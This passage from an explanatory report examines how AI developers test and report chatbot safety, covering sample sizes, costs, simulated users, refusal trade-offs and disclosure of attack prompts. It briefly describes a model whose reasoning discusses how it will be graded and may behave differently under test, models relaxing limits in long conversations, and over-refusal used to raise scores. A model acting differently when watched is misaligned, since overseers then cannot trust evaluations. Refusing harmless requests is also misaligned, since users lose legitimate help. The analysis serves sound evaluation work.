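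Several scores of 100% have no margin of error. The margin of error for child safety without a system prompt implies that about 140 conversations were tested. If Anthropic tested as many on claude.ai and all of them passed, the true failure rate could still be about 2%.

The system card doesn't give the number of turns in these conversation tests, the temperature, or how often the automated grades agree with human ones. For most of the method, it refers readers to the card for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's experts also read transcripts in each area and found a weakness that matters for long conversations. The model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, or helped before establishing what the user wanted. Developers can learn more about what to fix from this kind of finding than from a pass rate.

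OpenAI uses a different mix of tests. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers. The overview covers cases in which the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. Because these requests are deliberately difficult, their failure rates don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use either. The simulations that replay user traffic come closer to measuring that, although they test only one new reply at a time.

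Readers also need to know how precise the scores are. A table in OpenAI's October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card shows the score for attack planning with images falling from 1.000 to 0.995 between two versions, with no confidence interval. That drop could easily be chance if it came from one failure in 200 prompts, but not if it came from 50 failures in 10,000.

A report can also include a result without making it prominent. Simula's researchers found that the Fable 5 card disclosed that the model had become worse at handling self-harm, but under a reassuring headline. The Fable 5.1 card's summary calls the safety results mixed but omits the 60% score for self-harm conversations, which appears more than 60 pages later. A company that published its limits in advance would find it harder to present a failed test this way, because readers would know which numbers to look for.

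Mishra and colleagues note that the US government's AI Risk Management Framework calls for continuous measurement and monitoring but does not specify how to combine warning signs across a conversation.

### Is it too expensive?

The example plan needs 88,000 ordinary and crisis conversations, many of them long. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which allows a rough estimate. Suppose that each user message has 50 tokens and each reply has 300, plus 700 tokens of reasoning that the model does not read again. If the same model plays the user and the judge, the costs are:

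| Test | Cost per conversation | Conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| general users, 20 turns | about $2 | 80,000 | about $160,000 |
| users in crisis, 100 turns | about $32 | 8,000 | about $260,000 |

A conversation with five times as many turns costs about 16 times as much, because the model processes the whole history again at every turn. The total of about $420,000 excludes the cost of the system prompt, the attack campaigns and paying people to read flagged conversations. If two people each spent 15 minutes on every one of 880 conversations, the reading would take 440 hours.

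A large developer can afford this for a major release, and would pay less than the list price to run its own model. A small company could not easily afford it, but could make a narrower claim, use a cheaper model as the simulated user, or rely partly on the model developer's tests, as long as it tested its own system prompt and filters. Cost is a bigger problem for claims about very rare harm. Lowering the first limit to one in a million would take about eight million conversations and cost about $16 million. For such claims, a developer would need to use the methods for estimating rare events, or monitor the product after release and admit that the earlier tests could not establish the rate.

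### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Running more conversations cannot correct for simulated users who behave unlike real ones. A chatbot may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card reports on cases in which the model's written reasoning discusses how its work will be graded, and it lists awareness of evaluations among the reasons to be cautious about tests that find no failures.

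Testing with real people avoids some of these problems, but nobody should expose a person in crisis to an untested chatbot. A more practical approach is for the company to test with simulated users first, then release the chatbot to a limited group and compare the real conversations with the simulated ones. If real users ask for reassurance more often or stay much longer than simulated users did, the company should correct the simulator and repeat the test. Until it has made that comparison, its safety claim applies only to simulated users.

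### Would strict tests make chatbots refuse too much?

If every imperfect reply counts as a failure, a developer can improve the score by making the chatbot refuse more. Anthropic grades strictly to reveal more kinds of failure. Many of the Fable 5.1 replies it flagged about illegal drugs discouraged drug use but contained some procedural detail. Counting those replies the same as instructions for a weapon would lead the developer to fix the wrong problem.

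The company in the example avoids part of this difficulty by counting only serious harm. It should also set a limit on refusals of harmless requests and test that separately. In Anthropic's results, harmful replies to harmful requests fell from 53 to 5 in every 1,000 with claude.ai's system prompt, while refusals of sensitive but harmless requests rose from zero to about 3 in every 1,000. Most people would probably accept that exchange, but they need both figures to judge it.

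### Does publishing the tests help attackers?

Publishing a working attack prompt is dangerous because it makes the attack easy for others to find. To assess a safety claim, readers need the definition of harm, the product version and settings, the number and length of conversations, the failures, the judge's error rates and the attackers' budget, but not the prompt itself. Anthropic's description of its 400-call attacker gives much of this information without showing how to defeat the model. An independent tester could inspect the prompts in private and confirm that they match the public description.

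Outside testers can also have trouble keeping their test questions secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention requirement would have exposed its private questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Safety testers with hidden prompts face the same risk, since a developer that keeps the prompts could train its next model on them. Outside testers of a finished product therefore need an agreement about who may keep the conversations and for what purposes.
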